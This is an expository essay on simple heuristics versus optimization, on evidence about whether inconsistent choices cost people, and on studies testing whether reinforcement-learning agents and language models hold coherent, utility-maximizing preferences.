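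### Splitting money equally

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out how an investor should divide money among assets to get the best balance of return and risk, but according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, he divided his own retirement savings equally.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared this equal split with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's and several designed to cope with unreliable estimates. The researchers used past returns to choose each model's portfolio, then measured its later return relative to risk, the risk-free return that an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading it required. None of the models consistently beat the equal split on any measure. The model with the best balance of return and risk didn't beat the equal split by a statistically significant margin in any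 data set.

Their two-asset example shows what goes wrong. Suppose two assets are equally risky, both return 8% a year on average, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best split is half and half. But suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. For equally risky assets, the optimal holdings are proportional to each asset's return minus the correlation times the other's return:

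$$9 - 0.99\times 8 = 1.08, \qquad 8 - 0.99\times 9 = -0.91.$$

These add up to 0.17, so the investor should put 1.08/0.17, or 635% of her money, into the first asset and −535% into the second. The calculation is correct, but an error of one percentage point leads her to bet more than five times her wealth against an asset that is just as good as the other one.

The estimates improve with more data. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that, in conditions like those of the US stock market, Markowitz's model would need about 250 years of monthly returns to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 500 years with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. Optimization does better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large difference between the best portfolio and the equal split.

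DeMiguel and colleagues offer the equal split as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy. When Li tested optimized rules of this kind across data sets, they significantly outperformed the equal split in no more than 10% of the data sets, and most of the rules did worse overall.

### How ignoring information can help

Both results have the same explanation. The average squared error of a method's predictions is the sum of three parts:

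$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

When a method is applied to many different samples from the same environment, its *bias* is the difference between its average answer and the truth, and its *variance* is how much its answers differ from sample to sample. *Noise* is the unpredictability that no method can remove. To illustrate, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 days from London's daily temperatures in 2000. The more flexible the curve, the better it fitted the sample. But a moderately flexible curve best predicted the other days, because the most flexible ones also fitted the random variation in each sample.

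Suppose a baker wants to know how many more loaves a new recipe sells per day than the old one. The true difference is 3 loaves, but daily comparisons vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. If she averages $n$ days of comparisons, her estimate has no bias and a variance of $100/n$. If she ignores the data and assumes the recipes sell equally well, her estimate has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. Her assumption is therefore more accurate on average until she has 12 days of comparisons.

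She can do better than either by multiplying the average by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Her squared error is then

$$(1-w)^2 \times 9 + w^2 \times \frac{100}{n},$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{9}{9 + 100/n}.$$

| Days of data | Ignore the data | Use the average | Use the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 9 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 9 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

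Like the baker who assumes no difference, an equal-split investor treats all the assets alike. Take-the-best simplifies in a similar way by ranking each cue separately and ignoring how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that accounts for these dependencies by recalculating each cue's validity on the cases that earlier cues left undecided. This version fits known data better, but in the German city contest it predicted new data less accurately than take-the-best, at about the level of the neural network and the decision trees.

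A heuristic whose structure matches its environment's won't necessarily predict well. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which take-the-best had no bias. Take-the-best beat the more careful version in one and lost to it in the other, and in both cases almost the entire difference came from variance.

Methods that plan far ahead can do worse than simple heuristics, because errors accumulate. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a model in which parent birds decide which chick to feed. Parents that used a single cue, such as a chick's weight or hunger, raised faster-growing broods than parents that combined all the cues to predict the best course of action.

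### Who does the maximizing?

Chater and colleagues accept that simple rules can succeed, but deny that this counts against rational norms. In their view, researchers who use these norms claim only that people behave as if they followed them, without assuming that the mind does the calculations. A bird's wing is close to an optimal aerodynamic design, which helps explain its shape, although no bird calculated it. Similarly, statistics can explain why the take-the-best heuristic works for someone who knows no statistics.

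In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this reply mathematically precise. The baker's example contains a small version of their argument. Suppose she believes before seeing any sales that differences between recipes average zero, with a variance of $\tau^2$. The Bayesian estimate is then the average multiplied by

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 100/n}.$$

If $\tau^2$ is 9, this is the best weight calculated above. The weight shrinks to zero as $\tau^2$ does, so a Bayesian who was certain that the recipes sold equally well would ignore the data. Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are likewise limiting cases of Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior beliefs. Ordinary regression lies at the opposite extreme, and methods between the extremes did best in all their simulations. This suggests that the heuristics beat regression because regression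 gave small samples too much weight, and that giving information less weight would have worked even better than ignoring it.

Their analysis leaves out the cost of computation. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths include it in what they call *resource-rational analysis*. The best heuristic $h$ is the one that maximizes

$$E[U(h)] - C(h),$$

the expected utility of its results minus the cost of using it. Suppose a correct answer is worth a dollar, take-the-best is right 71% of the time, and a Bayesian network is right 74% of the time. The network's extra accuracy is worth three cents per question. If running it costs five cents more than running take-the-best, the heuristic is the better choice, but if it costs one cent more, the network is.

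Todd and Gigerenzer object to theories of this kind because working out whether further thought is worthwhile can take even more knowledge and computation than the original problem. Savage had a similar worry about his own theory, which would require a person betting on a remote digit of pi to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He suspected that including this cost in the theory would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

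A defender can answer, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did about starlings, that the agent only has to follow a rule that something else has optimized. A designer can do this as well as natural selection can. But the maximization then happens outside the agent. Todd and Gigerenzer give the example of a decision tree that sorts heart attack patients by risk with at most three questions:

1. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high.
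2. If not, and the patient is younger than 62.5, the risk is low.
3. For everyone else, the answer depends on whether the patient has a particular kind of fast heartbeat.

The tree was more accurate than some complex statistical methods. Building such a tree can take a lot of computation, but a doctor needs none to use it. If a new drug started causing dangerous heart attacks in young people whose blood pressure stayed normal, a doctor following the tree would classify them as low risk. A doctor maximizing the expected number of lives saved would change her classification once she learned about the drug.

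Some agents can revise their own rules. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants judged which of two companies was more creditworthy and then learned the right answer. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and for the other group, a weighted sum of all the cues did. Choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. The participants therefore did some of the maximizing themselves, but by gradually adjusting to feedback on one task, which is far from applying a single utility function to everything they do.

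### More data and more computing power

Cheaper computing removes the advantage that heuristics get from saving effort. In the example above, the Bayesian network becomes the better choice as soon as its extra cost falls below three cents. Heuristics also benefit from low variance, and faster computers don't by themselves remove that advantage. A supercomputer doesn't give an investor with ten years of returns any more data, although she can use it to find better ways of discounting unreliable estimates.

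More data does remove the simple heuristic's advantage, but the amount needed depends on the problem. The baker needs 12 days of data and the investor needs 250 years. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) reports that a probabilistic version of Take The Best beat logistic regression on three of four data sets. On the fourth, a large set of mileage data, logistic regression was the best method at every training size except the smallest.

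The contests are therefore poor evidence about tasks for which AI systems have plenty of relevant data. The largest of the 20 data sets had 395 objects, while developers train language models on trillions of words. What a model learns from that text can also act as a prior belief on a new task, and so reduce variance even when the task offers few examples. Flexible models don't always have high variance, either. Very large neural networks often predict new cases well, even though they have enough adjustable parameters to memorize their training data.

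The results carry over better to decisions for which good data are scarce for any decision-maker, such as how to respond to a new kind of financial crisis. Simple rules may remain competitive there. But a system that divides its money almost equally isn't necessarily following a simple rule, because a maximizer that accounted for the unreliability of its estimates might do the same. An experimenter could distinguish the two by simulating a stable market and gradually giving the system centuries of returns. A maximizer would move away from the equal split as its estimates improved, while a system with a fixed rule wouldn't.

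Even if more data and computing power made every simple prediction rule obsolete, they would improve only an agent's beliefs. Every contest had a fixed goal, such as naming the larger city or earning a good return for the risk. An AI purchasing agent that predicted every delivery date perfectly could still pay ten times as much to save a day on chairs as on equally urgent laptops.

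## What inconsistency costs people

An agent as inconsistent as that purchasing agent wastes its owner's money. If such losses are large and common, pressure to succeed should make competent agents consistent. Psychologists have documented inconsistent choices in people for half a century, so people are a good group to check for these losses.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) searched the research literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They use "coherence" broadly, to cover the rules of logic and probability as well as consistent preferences.

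| Inconsistency | Publications found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive preferences | 107 | No case of a trader continually exploiting a person |
| Preference reversals | 1,036 | Four studies tested for a cost |
| Violations of regularity or independence of irrelevant alternatives | 200 | None |
| Framing effects | Several hundred | Indirect signs in a few studies of negotiation |

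(A framing effect is a change of choice when somebody describes the same facts differently, for example as losses instead of gains. Negotiators who thought in terms of losses usually reached fewer deals, which could lower the grades of business students who negotiated for course credit. But thinking this way sometimes raised the two sides' combined profit.)

In October 2011 one of the three also wrote to a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers on judgment and decision-making, asking for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, sicker or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, only one of which seemed worth a closer look. Its participants bet as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. The bets were hypothetical, though Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar with real payoffs.

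Most of the publications never tested for a cost, so these counts don't mean that 107 research teams tried to pump money out of somebody and failed. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence of costs isn't evidence that there are none, and suggest two reasons why evidence is lacking. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need proof, or they may have looked, found nothing and been unable to publish. In the first case we don't know how large the costs are, and in the second they are probably small.

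A cost can also go unnoticed because no trader is involved. One of the ten suggestions was a 2011 paper by Azar on whether shoppers try too hard to save on cheap items and not hard enough on expensive ones. Arkes and colleagues set it aside because its outcomes were hypothetical. Suppose a shopper drives 20 minutes to save €5 on a pen but won't do the same to save €15 on a laptop. If she reversed the two decisions, she would be €10 richer for the same driving, but she may never realize it.

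### What happens when somebody does exploit people

Preference reversals are the only kind of inconsistency that experimenters have repeatedly punished. Suppose a woman can choose between two lottery tickets with about the same average winnings. Ticket A has a high chance of a modest prize, and ticket B has a low chance of a large one. She chooses A, but when an experimenter asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each ticket, she says $3 for A and $5 for B. Her preferences form a cycle, since she prefers B to $4, $4 to A, and A to B.

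If she is also willing to buy at those prices, a trader can exploit her:

1. She starts with $2 and pays $5 for B, which puts her $3 in debt.
2. The trader offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts because she prefers A.
3. The trader buys A from her for $3.

She now has no ticket and no money, so the round has cost her $2.

Without the trader, she would have lost almost nothing. In a pair of bets from 1971, one gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Their average values are $3.86 and $3.85, so a person who wavers between them gives up, on average, at most about a cent each time.

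In the four studies that tested for a cost, the experimenters acted as the trader, and most participants learned quickly. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found an initial reversal rate of 33%, which halved after three rounds of exploitation and was below 5% after the ninth. In a group they could exploit without limit, Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals at first and only one after three transactions. When they limited themselves to two transactions, the number fell from 39 to five. In a later study by Cherry and Shogren, all but two of 54 participants stopped reversing after three rounds. The exception was a 1985 study by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien. Reversals there were already rare and became no rarer, but the average cost of each one fell by 39%. In the example above, that would mean losing about $1.22 per round instead of $2.

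Both sides of the argument about coherence can use these results. They support the premise that agents stop making inconsistent choices when those choices visibly cost them money. But the experimenters had to supply the trader, and people had stayed inconsistent until then because they rarely lost anything by it. The change needed is also very small. The woman with the lottery tickets only has to lower her price for B to $3, and she can keep all her other preferences. Even if she applied the lesson to other gambles, she would still be far from having one utility function for everything she does.

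Experience that doesn't show people the cost of reversals has had less reliable effects. Cox and Grether found that reversals became much less common over five rounds of an auction. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds of choices with real money. In an experiment by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, exposure to a market eliminated the usual reversal but made the opposite one more common, in which people chose the long shot but put a higher price on the safe bet.

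Sometimes the cost of an inconsistency falls on somebody else. Arkes and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 judges and other legal professionals and 127 law students read realistic files from rape trials with DNA evidence. The files gave the same information about the reliability of the DNA test either as probabilities or as counts, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source. Of the professionals, 45% found the defendant guilty when they read probabilities and 32% when they read counts. The figures for students were 55% and 33%. With so few professionals, their difference could easily be chance, but the students' verdicts differed in the same direction. A defendant could go to prison because of how an expert witness phrased the evidence, while the judge loses nothing and so has little reason to change.

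### Consistent beliefs that are wrong

Consistency might still help people indirectly if consistent people understood the world better. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested this in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, studying 133 men, nearly all economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. The topic was the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

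An interviewer told each man that 5% of symptomless men in their fifties test positive and that 2.5% have the cancer. He then had to estimate the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer}\mid\text{positive})}{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{cancer})} = \frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{positive})} = \frac{0.025}{0.05} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

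The first answer should therefore be half the second. A man who said 40% and 80% was consistent, as was one who said 10% and 20%. The published estimates are 34% and 68%.

To measure accuracy, the interviewer had also asked how likely an American man is to be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime, and how likely he is to die of it. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was practically zero (−0.042). The 24 men whose answers had exactly the right ratio were typically wrong about the lifetime risks by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the others. The two least accurate men were both perfectly consistent.

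Inconsistency didn't predict whether a man had taken the PSA test either, but men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have had it, other things being equal. Only about a third of the men said they had weighed the pros and cons.

The sample was large enough that the study would very probably have detected a correlation of one-third, but it could have missed a weak one. The two measures also test different things, since the ratio tests whether a man can do a piece of arithmetic, while the lifetime risks are medical facts he couldn't work out that way. Berg and colleagues don't rule out benefits from consistency elsewhere, but their result is good evidence against using consistency as a stand-in for knowledge.

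### Inconsistent people who earned more

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010) had earlier found, in *Inconsistency Pays?*, that inconsistent people seemed to earn more. They gave 881 Canadians 40 choices between earlier and later payments and 32 choices that mostly involved risk. They classed 758 people as inconsistent about time, because their willingness to wait a month or a year for more money depended on when the wait began, and 553 as violating expected-utility theory. On average, people who were inconsistent about time earned $213 more than those who were consistent, and people who violated the theory earned $112 more than those who obeyed it. These differences are large, since only $1,159 separated the highest earner from the lowest. The earnings are calculated from all 72 choices, with future payments discounted at 5% a year, and are not what participants took home.

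Two of the choices show where the extra money comes from. One was between $65 today and $195 in a year, and the other was between $65 in a year and $195 in two years.

| | First choice | Second choice | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the early payment | $65 today | $65 in a year | $127 |
| Waits only in the second choice | $65 today | $195 in two years | $242 |
| Always waits | $195 in a year | $195 in two years | $363 |

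The person in the middle row, who is inconsistent about time, does better than someone who is always impatient and worse than someone who is always patient. In the experiment, many of the consistent people were impatient. On one pair of question sets, 36% of people who gave the same answers both times always took the early payment, and 23% always waited. Of those who changed their answers, 43% always waited in the second set.

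Berg and colleagues say that consistent people earned less because most of them were consistently impatient or consistently averse to risk. They also report that controlling for risk-taking, income and other characteristics didn't eliminate inconsistent people's advantage. But a person who waited whenever waiting paid more than 5% would earn the maximum possible on the time choices and be perfectly consistent. The experiment therefore shows that consistency is worth little to people whose preferences reduce their earnings, not that inconsistency is itself beneficial.

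The result for expected-utility violators is weaker still, because some of them may not have violated the theory. In one choice, people could have $60 for certain or an even chance of $120 or nothing. In another, the alternative to the certain $60 was an even chance of $80 or $40. The paper counts anyone who gambled in only one of these choices as a violator, unless they were indifferent to risk, and this pair accounts for 422 of the 553 supposed violators. But if $0, $40, $60, $80 and $120 have utilities of 0, 5, 6, 7.5 and 9, the first gamble has an expected utility of 4.5 and the second 6.25, against 6 for the certain $60, so a maximizer would refuse the first gamble and accept the second.

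### Consistency and household wealth

The best evidence that consistent people do better comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave a test of consistency to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

Each participant made 25 decisions about how to split points between two accounts, X and Y, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other, and the prices changed between decisions. Suppose a participant can afford 100 points in X, 50 in Y, or a mixture in one decision, and she takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another, she can afford 50 in X, 100 in Y, or a mixture, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. In each decision, the combination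 she chose in the other would have used only 80% of her budget. No utility function that always rises with extra points fits both choices.

Her score would be 0.8, the largest fraction of her budgets at which the contradiction disappears. Her inconsistency left her worse off in the first decision, where she accepted an even chance of 20 or 40 points when she could have had an even chance of 30 or 40. The participants' average score was 0.88, so they may have wasted as much as 12% of their budgets. People with low incomes scored about three percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and older people scored about five percentage points lower than younger people.

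Choi and colleagues used the consistency score of the person who handled the household's finances to study wealth. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, or about €17,000 at the median wealth of €93,000. The link hardly changed when they controlled for past income, education, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and how long people expected to live. Households where this person was more consistent were also more likely to own their homes, which the Dutch tax system strongly favors.

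Cognitive ability might explain the link between consistency and wealth, but the researchers could test this only partly. Some participants had taken a three-question test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth, and controlling for scores on this test somewhat weakened the link between consistency and wealth. A longer intelligence test might have weakened it further.

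Inconsistency itself is also unlikely to have cost these households 18% of their wealth. People who make contradictory choices between two accounts may also misread a mortgage offer or forget to compare pension plans, and those mistakes would make them poorer even if none of their preferences conflicted. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. But that ability may be hard to capture in one test. A second experiment with members of the same panel estimated how often each person chose at random, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.18 among the 624 people who took part in both.

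A perfect score also doesn't make someone an expected-utility maximizer, because the test requires complete and transitive preferences but not independence. Somebody who put every point in account X would score 1, even though X was often the more expensive account and both were equally likely to pay. The researchers calculated a stricter score that penalizes this mistake, but it didn't help predict wealth once they knew the ordinary score.

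Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, challenges the link between consistency and ability more directly. He argues that properties unrelated to consistency may explain the positive correlations reported by others, and he designed an experiment to separate consistency from those properties. Less sophisticated people in the experiment often followed simple rules and so chose consistently, while more sophisticated people deliberately randomized and so appeared inconsistent. Passing a consistency test is weak evidence of competence if a crude rule is enough to pass it, as with the mice whose options differed in only one way.

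A larger survey also found no link between success and good decisions. According to Columbia Public Health, almost 5,000 people in 27 countries answered questions designed to reveal ten biases, such as preferring money now to a larger amount later. Poor decisions were as common among people with high incomes as among those with low incomes, including people who had escaped poverty. The survey is only indirect evidence about coherence because it measured something broader than consistency. Preferring money now can be consistent, as the Canadian experiment showed.

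Studies of household finance show people losing money by their own standards. Choi and colleagues cite 2009 research by Agarwal and others on people who transferred balances between credit cards and then used the cards in ways that were strictly worse than an available alternative. Searches for "money pump" or "preference reversal" would probably miss such work. But a bank can profit from these mistakes just because customers misunderstand the terms, even if their preferences aren't cyclic.

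### Paying for coherence with accuracy

People with limited time may have to choose between being consistent and choosing well. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of somebody choosing among three cars with automatic transmissions.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
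| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who cares about price first and safety second could always choose the cheaper car and use safety only to break ties. His choices would never form a cycle, but he would buy a one-star car over a four-star car to save a dollar. A sensible improvement is to let safety decide whenever the prices differ by less than $1,000. Suppose car A is safer than B, B is safer than C, and the price differences between A and B and between B and C are both under $1,000. He chooses A over B and B over C. But if A costs $1,200 more than C, he chooses C over A, so his preferences are now cyclic.

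He could avoid the cycle by putting a price on safety. If each star is worth $500 to him, he should rank the cars A, C, B, which is at least as sensible as following either rule. So the trade-off exists only if weighing every feature takes too much effort. It hardly does for three cars with two features each, but it easily could for 50 cars with 30 features each.

Thorstad argues that using several strategies also makes people less consistent. A shopper who compares two cereals carefully once and then buys the better one out of habit may keep buying it after its box shrinks and its price rises. When she compares them again, she switches, although nothing has changed since the week before. She could have avoided this reversal by never comparing them again, or by using one crude rule every week, but then she would have kept buying the worse cereal.

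Some theorems seem to rule out such a trade-off, at least for beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. If we score her by adding the squared errors of the two forecasts, she gets $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whether it rains or not. Changing both forecasts to 50% would reduce her total to 0.50 in either case. For standard measures of error, every incoherent set of probabilities has a nearby coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

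But the theorems compare finished sets of beliefs, while a person has to choose how to form them. Imagine a second forecaster who studies the weather maps and gives an 85% chance of rain and a 20% chance of no rain, which add up to 105%. If it rains on 85% of such days, her average error is about 0.258, roughly half that of a perfectly coherent forecaster who always says 50%. Making her forecasts coherent would reduce her error by only 0.001, so she should use a spare ten minutes to study the maps instead.

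Thorstad's cases are constructed, so they show that the trade-off is possible but not how often people face it. As support, he cites evidence that other animals choose more coherently than people, and that researchers have found incoherence mostly in the more sophisticated species. But a worm with 302 neurons makes cyclic choices and decoys affect what slime molds choose, and these findings don't fit that pattern well.

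Full coherence can also take a lot of work to check. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances, which makes 3,000 beliefs and about 4.5 million pairs. At one second per pair, checking them all would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years of working days that Arkes and colleagues give, and a computer could do it almost instantly. But some contradictions appear only in larger sets. Any two of "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cas" and "Cas is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't. The number of possible sets doubles with every added belief. For networks of probabilistic beliefs, Arkes and colleagues report that checking coherence is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, even on a powerful computer.

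## Tests of AI systems for maximization and consistent preferences

Biologists have to guess what a starling maximizes, but researchers who train an artificial forager choose its reward, so they can test its behavior against that reward from the start. Like biologists, researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, have to work out from a model's choices whether it maximizes anything.

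### Artificial foragers

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) put agents in a simulated world with two food patches. Each step inside a patch gave an agent about 1% less reward than the step before. Entering one patch refilled the other, so the agent had to keep deciding when to leave. It could see how much was left in a patch because the patches darkened as they ran down.

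The agents learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Twelve of them trained for 120 million steps each, with the distance to the patches varying from 5 to 12 meters. By the end, they left a patch after about 122 steps on average and then traveled for about 58. They stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra meter of distance, which fits the trend the marginal value theorem predicts. But on average they left 16 steps later than the theorem's optimum, and most animals also leave too late.

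The agents' training can explain why they stayed too long. It *discounted* future rewards, so a reward counted for less the later it came. Leaving a patch means travelling without reward, so discounting gives an agent a reason to delay. Agents trained with less discounting left closer to the theorem's time. Wispinski and colleagues also calculated the best leaving time for the discounted reward, and the agents overstayed it by an average of only 0.9 steps (standard error 2.8).

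Biologists also change the currency after a failed prediction, but here the researchers had set the discount rates before the agents started. This is therefore better evidence of maximization than most of the bird studies provide. The match is also surprisingly close. Overstaying by 16 steps reduces the total reward in this task by less than 1%, so training can't have pushed the agents very hard toward the exact optimum.

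An agent may not need to compare average rates to behave like this. In the agent the researchers examined most closely, some network units became more active over the course of a visit, and their activity rose faster on visits that ended early. Neurons in foraging monkeys show a similar pattern. The pattern fits the threshold mechanism described earlier, although Wispinski and colleagues caution that other mechanisms could also explain it.

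Three years later, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared agents with and without a *world model*, a learned simulation that lets an agent predict what it will see and earn next. Their patches ran down at the same rate, in a simpler two-dimensional game with four maps. The agent with a world model stayed about as long as the theorem prescribes, though it tended to overstay on three of the maps. One of the two agents without a world model never learned the task. The other stayed far too long on every map, and longest where the patches were closest together, where it should have left soonest.

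Fonseca and colleagues attribute near-optimal foraging to the ability to anticipate. But the agents in the 2022 study had no world model and also came close to their optimum, after 80 times as much training, so a world model may just make learning faster. Fonseca and colleagues also didn't tune each algorithm's settings, which could have handicapped some more than others.

Both studies tested agents only under conditions like those they had trained in. An agent could have passed either test by learning to leave when the patch reached a certain shade, adjusted for distance. Changing how quickly the patches ran down could have distinguished an agent that maximizes its reward from one that follows such a rule, but neither study did this.

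### From forced choices to a utility function

Developers train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with many kinds of feedback, so there is no obvious currency to test it against. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, instead tried to recover a utility function from the choices that models make. Several later studies borrowed their method:

1. Write a list of outcomes. Theirs had 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property.
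2. Show the model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer, and tell it to answer only "A" or "B".
3. Repeat the question, swap the order of the options, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Give each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen to match the recorded choices as closely as possible.
5. Use these numbers to predict choices that weren't part of the fit.

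The variance is there because models, like animals, don't always give the same answer. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, divide the gap between their average utilities by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

The model should then choose $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, using the normal-distribution function from the energy-budget rule.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot 84% of the time, and the parrot over a mug 84% of the time. Average utilities of 2 for the kayak, 1 for the parrot and 0 for the mug, each with a variance of 0.5, fit both results. They also predict that the model will pick the kayak over the mug 98% of the time. If it instead picks the mug over the kayak 84% of the time, its preferences form a cycle and no utilities fit all three results. The best fit then gives all three options equal utility, which predicts a 50% chance of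 either choice in every pair.

Because the method swaps the options, a model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time. The method then records it as indifferent between the outcomes, even though it is responding to the option's label or position.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues applied the method to 23 models. They sampled trios of outcomes and calculated the chance that a model's preferences formed a cycle. This chance fell steeply as models became more capable, to less than 1% in the largest ones. Random answers would give 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models.

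An agent can have transitive preferences without maximizing expected utility, so the researchers also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Larger models came closer to valuing each lottery at its expected utility, even when the question didn't state the probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of wins by individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

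GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, discounted future money *hyperbolically*, which fits less well with maximization. A hyperbolic discounter's willingness to wait depends on when the wait begins, as it did for many of the Canadians who chose between earlier and later payments. Hyperbolic discounting also described larger models better than smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems, some of them disturbing, have emerged in language models. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a model can answer one kind of question consistently without being a global utility maximizer. For it to be one, the same utility function would also have to describe its choices in other tasks and guide its actions as well as its answers.

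A later experiment, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), supports the trend toward consistency. Twenty models chose between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work, and had to carry out their choices. Cycles again became rarer with capability, and preferences became stronger. Models were more inclined to pick the short version of a task when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Several models strongly favored an option because of its position, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

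### Decoys for language models

A test much like the decoy experiments on birds appears in Buchanan and Foster (2026), *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Twelve models chose among investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. A language model makes such a choice by giving each possible answer $i$ a score $u_i$ and converting the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}, \qquad \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A-u_B)/\tau}.$$

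The *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how random the choice is. If A and B keep their scores when the experimenter adds a third portfolio, C, the model will obey the constant-ratio rule from the animal experiments. But a model computes its scores from the entire prompt, so adding C can change the scores of A and B.

Buchanan and Foster found that adding a portfolio that was clearly worse than another one on offer could shift how strongly a model preferred one of the original two over the other. Moving a portfolio to a different place on the menu could also change its score. The models' choices were still perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably rejected the clearly worse options. So their preferences kept a fairly stable order while varying in strength, and that variation matters only when two options are nearly tied. Bateson's starlings showed a similar pattern when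 they chose among variable food sources.

The models had to answer without first working through the problem, so the results may describe quick associations better than the considered choices of an AI agent managing somebody's savings.

### A better version of the same option

Someone who prefers a decent generator to a weekend away should also prefer an excellent generator to the weekend away. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether models' preferences extend to options outside the original list.

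They started with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above it. The versions differed in the quality or severity of one thing, not in its quantity. Human reviewers had 35 ladders revised, and GPT-5.5 then checked that each version was better than the one below. One hundred ladders passed.

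The researchers compared every version with the same 30 outcomes from outside its ladder, repeating each comparison 20 times. Each combination of a ladder and an outside outcome gave a curve of seven win rates, one for each version. A curve passed if the win rate never fell as the version got better. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and an average of 59.5% passed across 16 model configurations. The table gives the pass rates for models tested both with and without *reasoning*, a mode in which a model works through a question in writing before it answers.

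| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues argue that these results contradict the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning seems to help more than size does, although it lowered GLM-4.5's score.

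When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet more than half of its curves failed. Its answers about the ladder therefore don't fit well with its answers about the outside outcomes.

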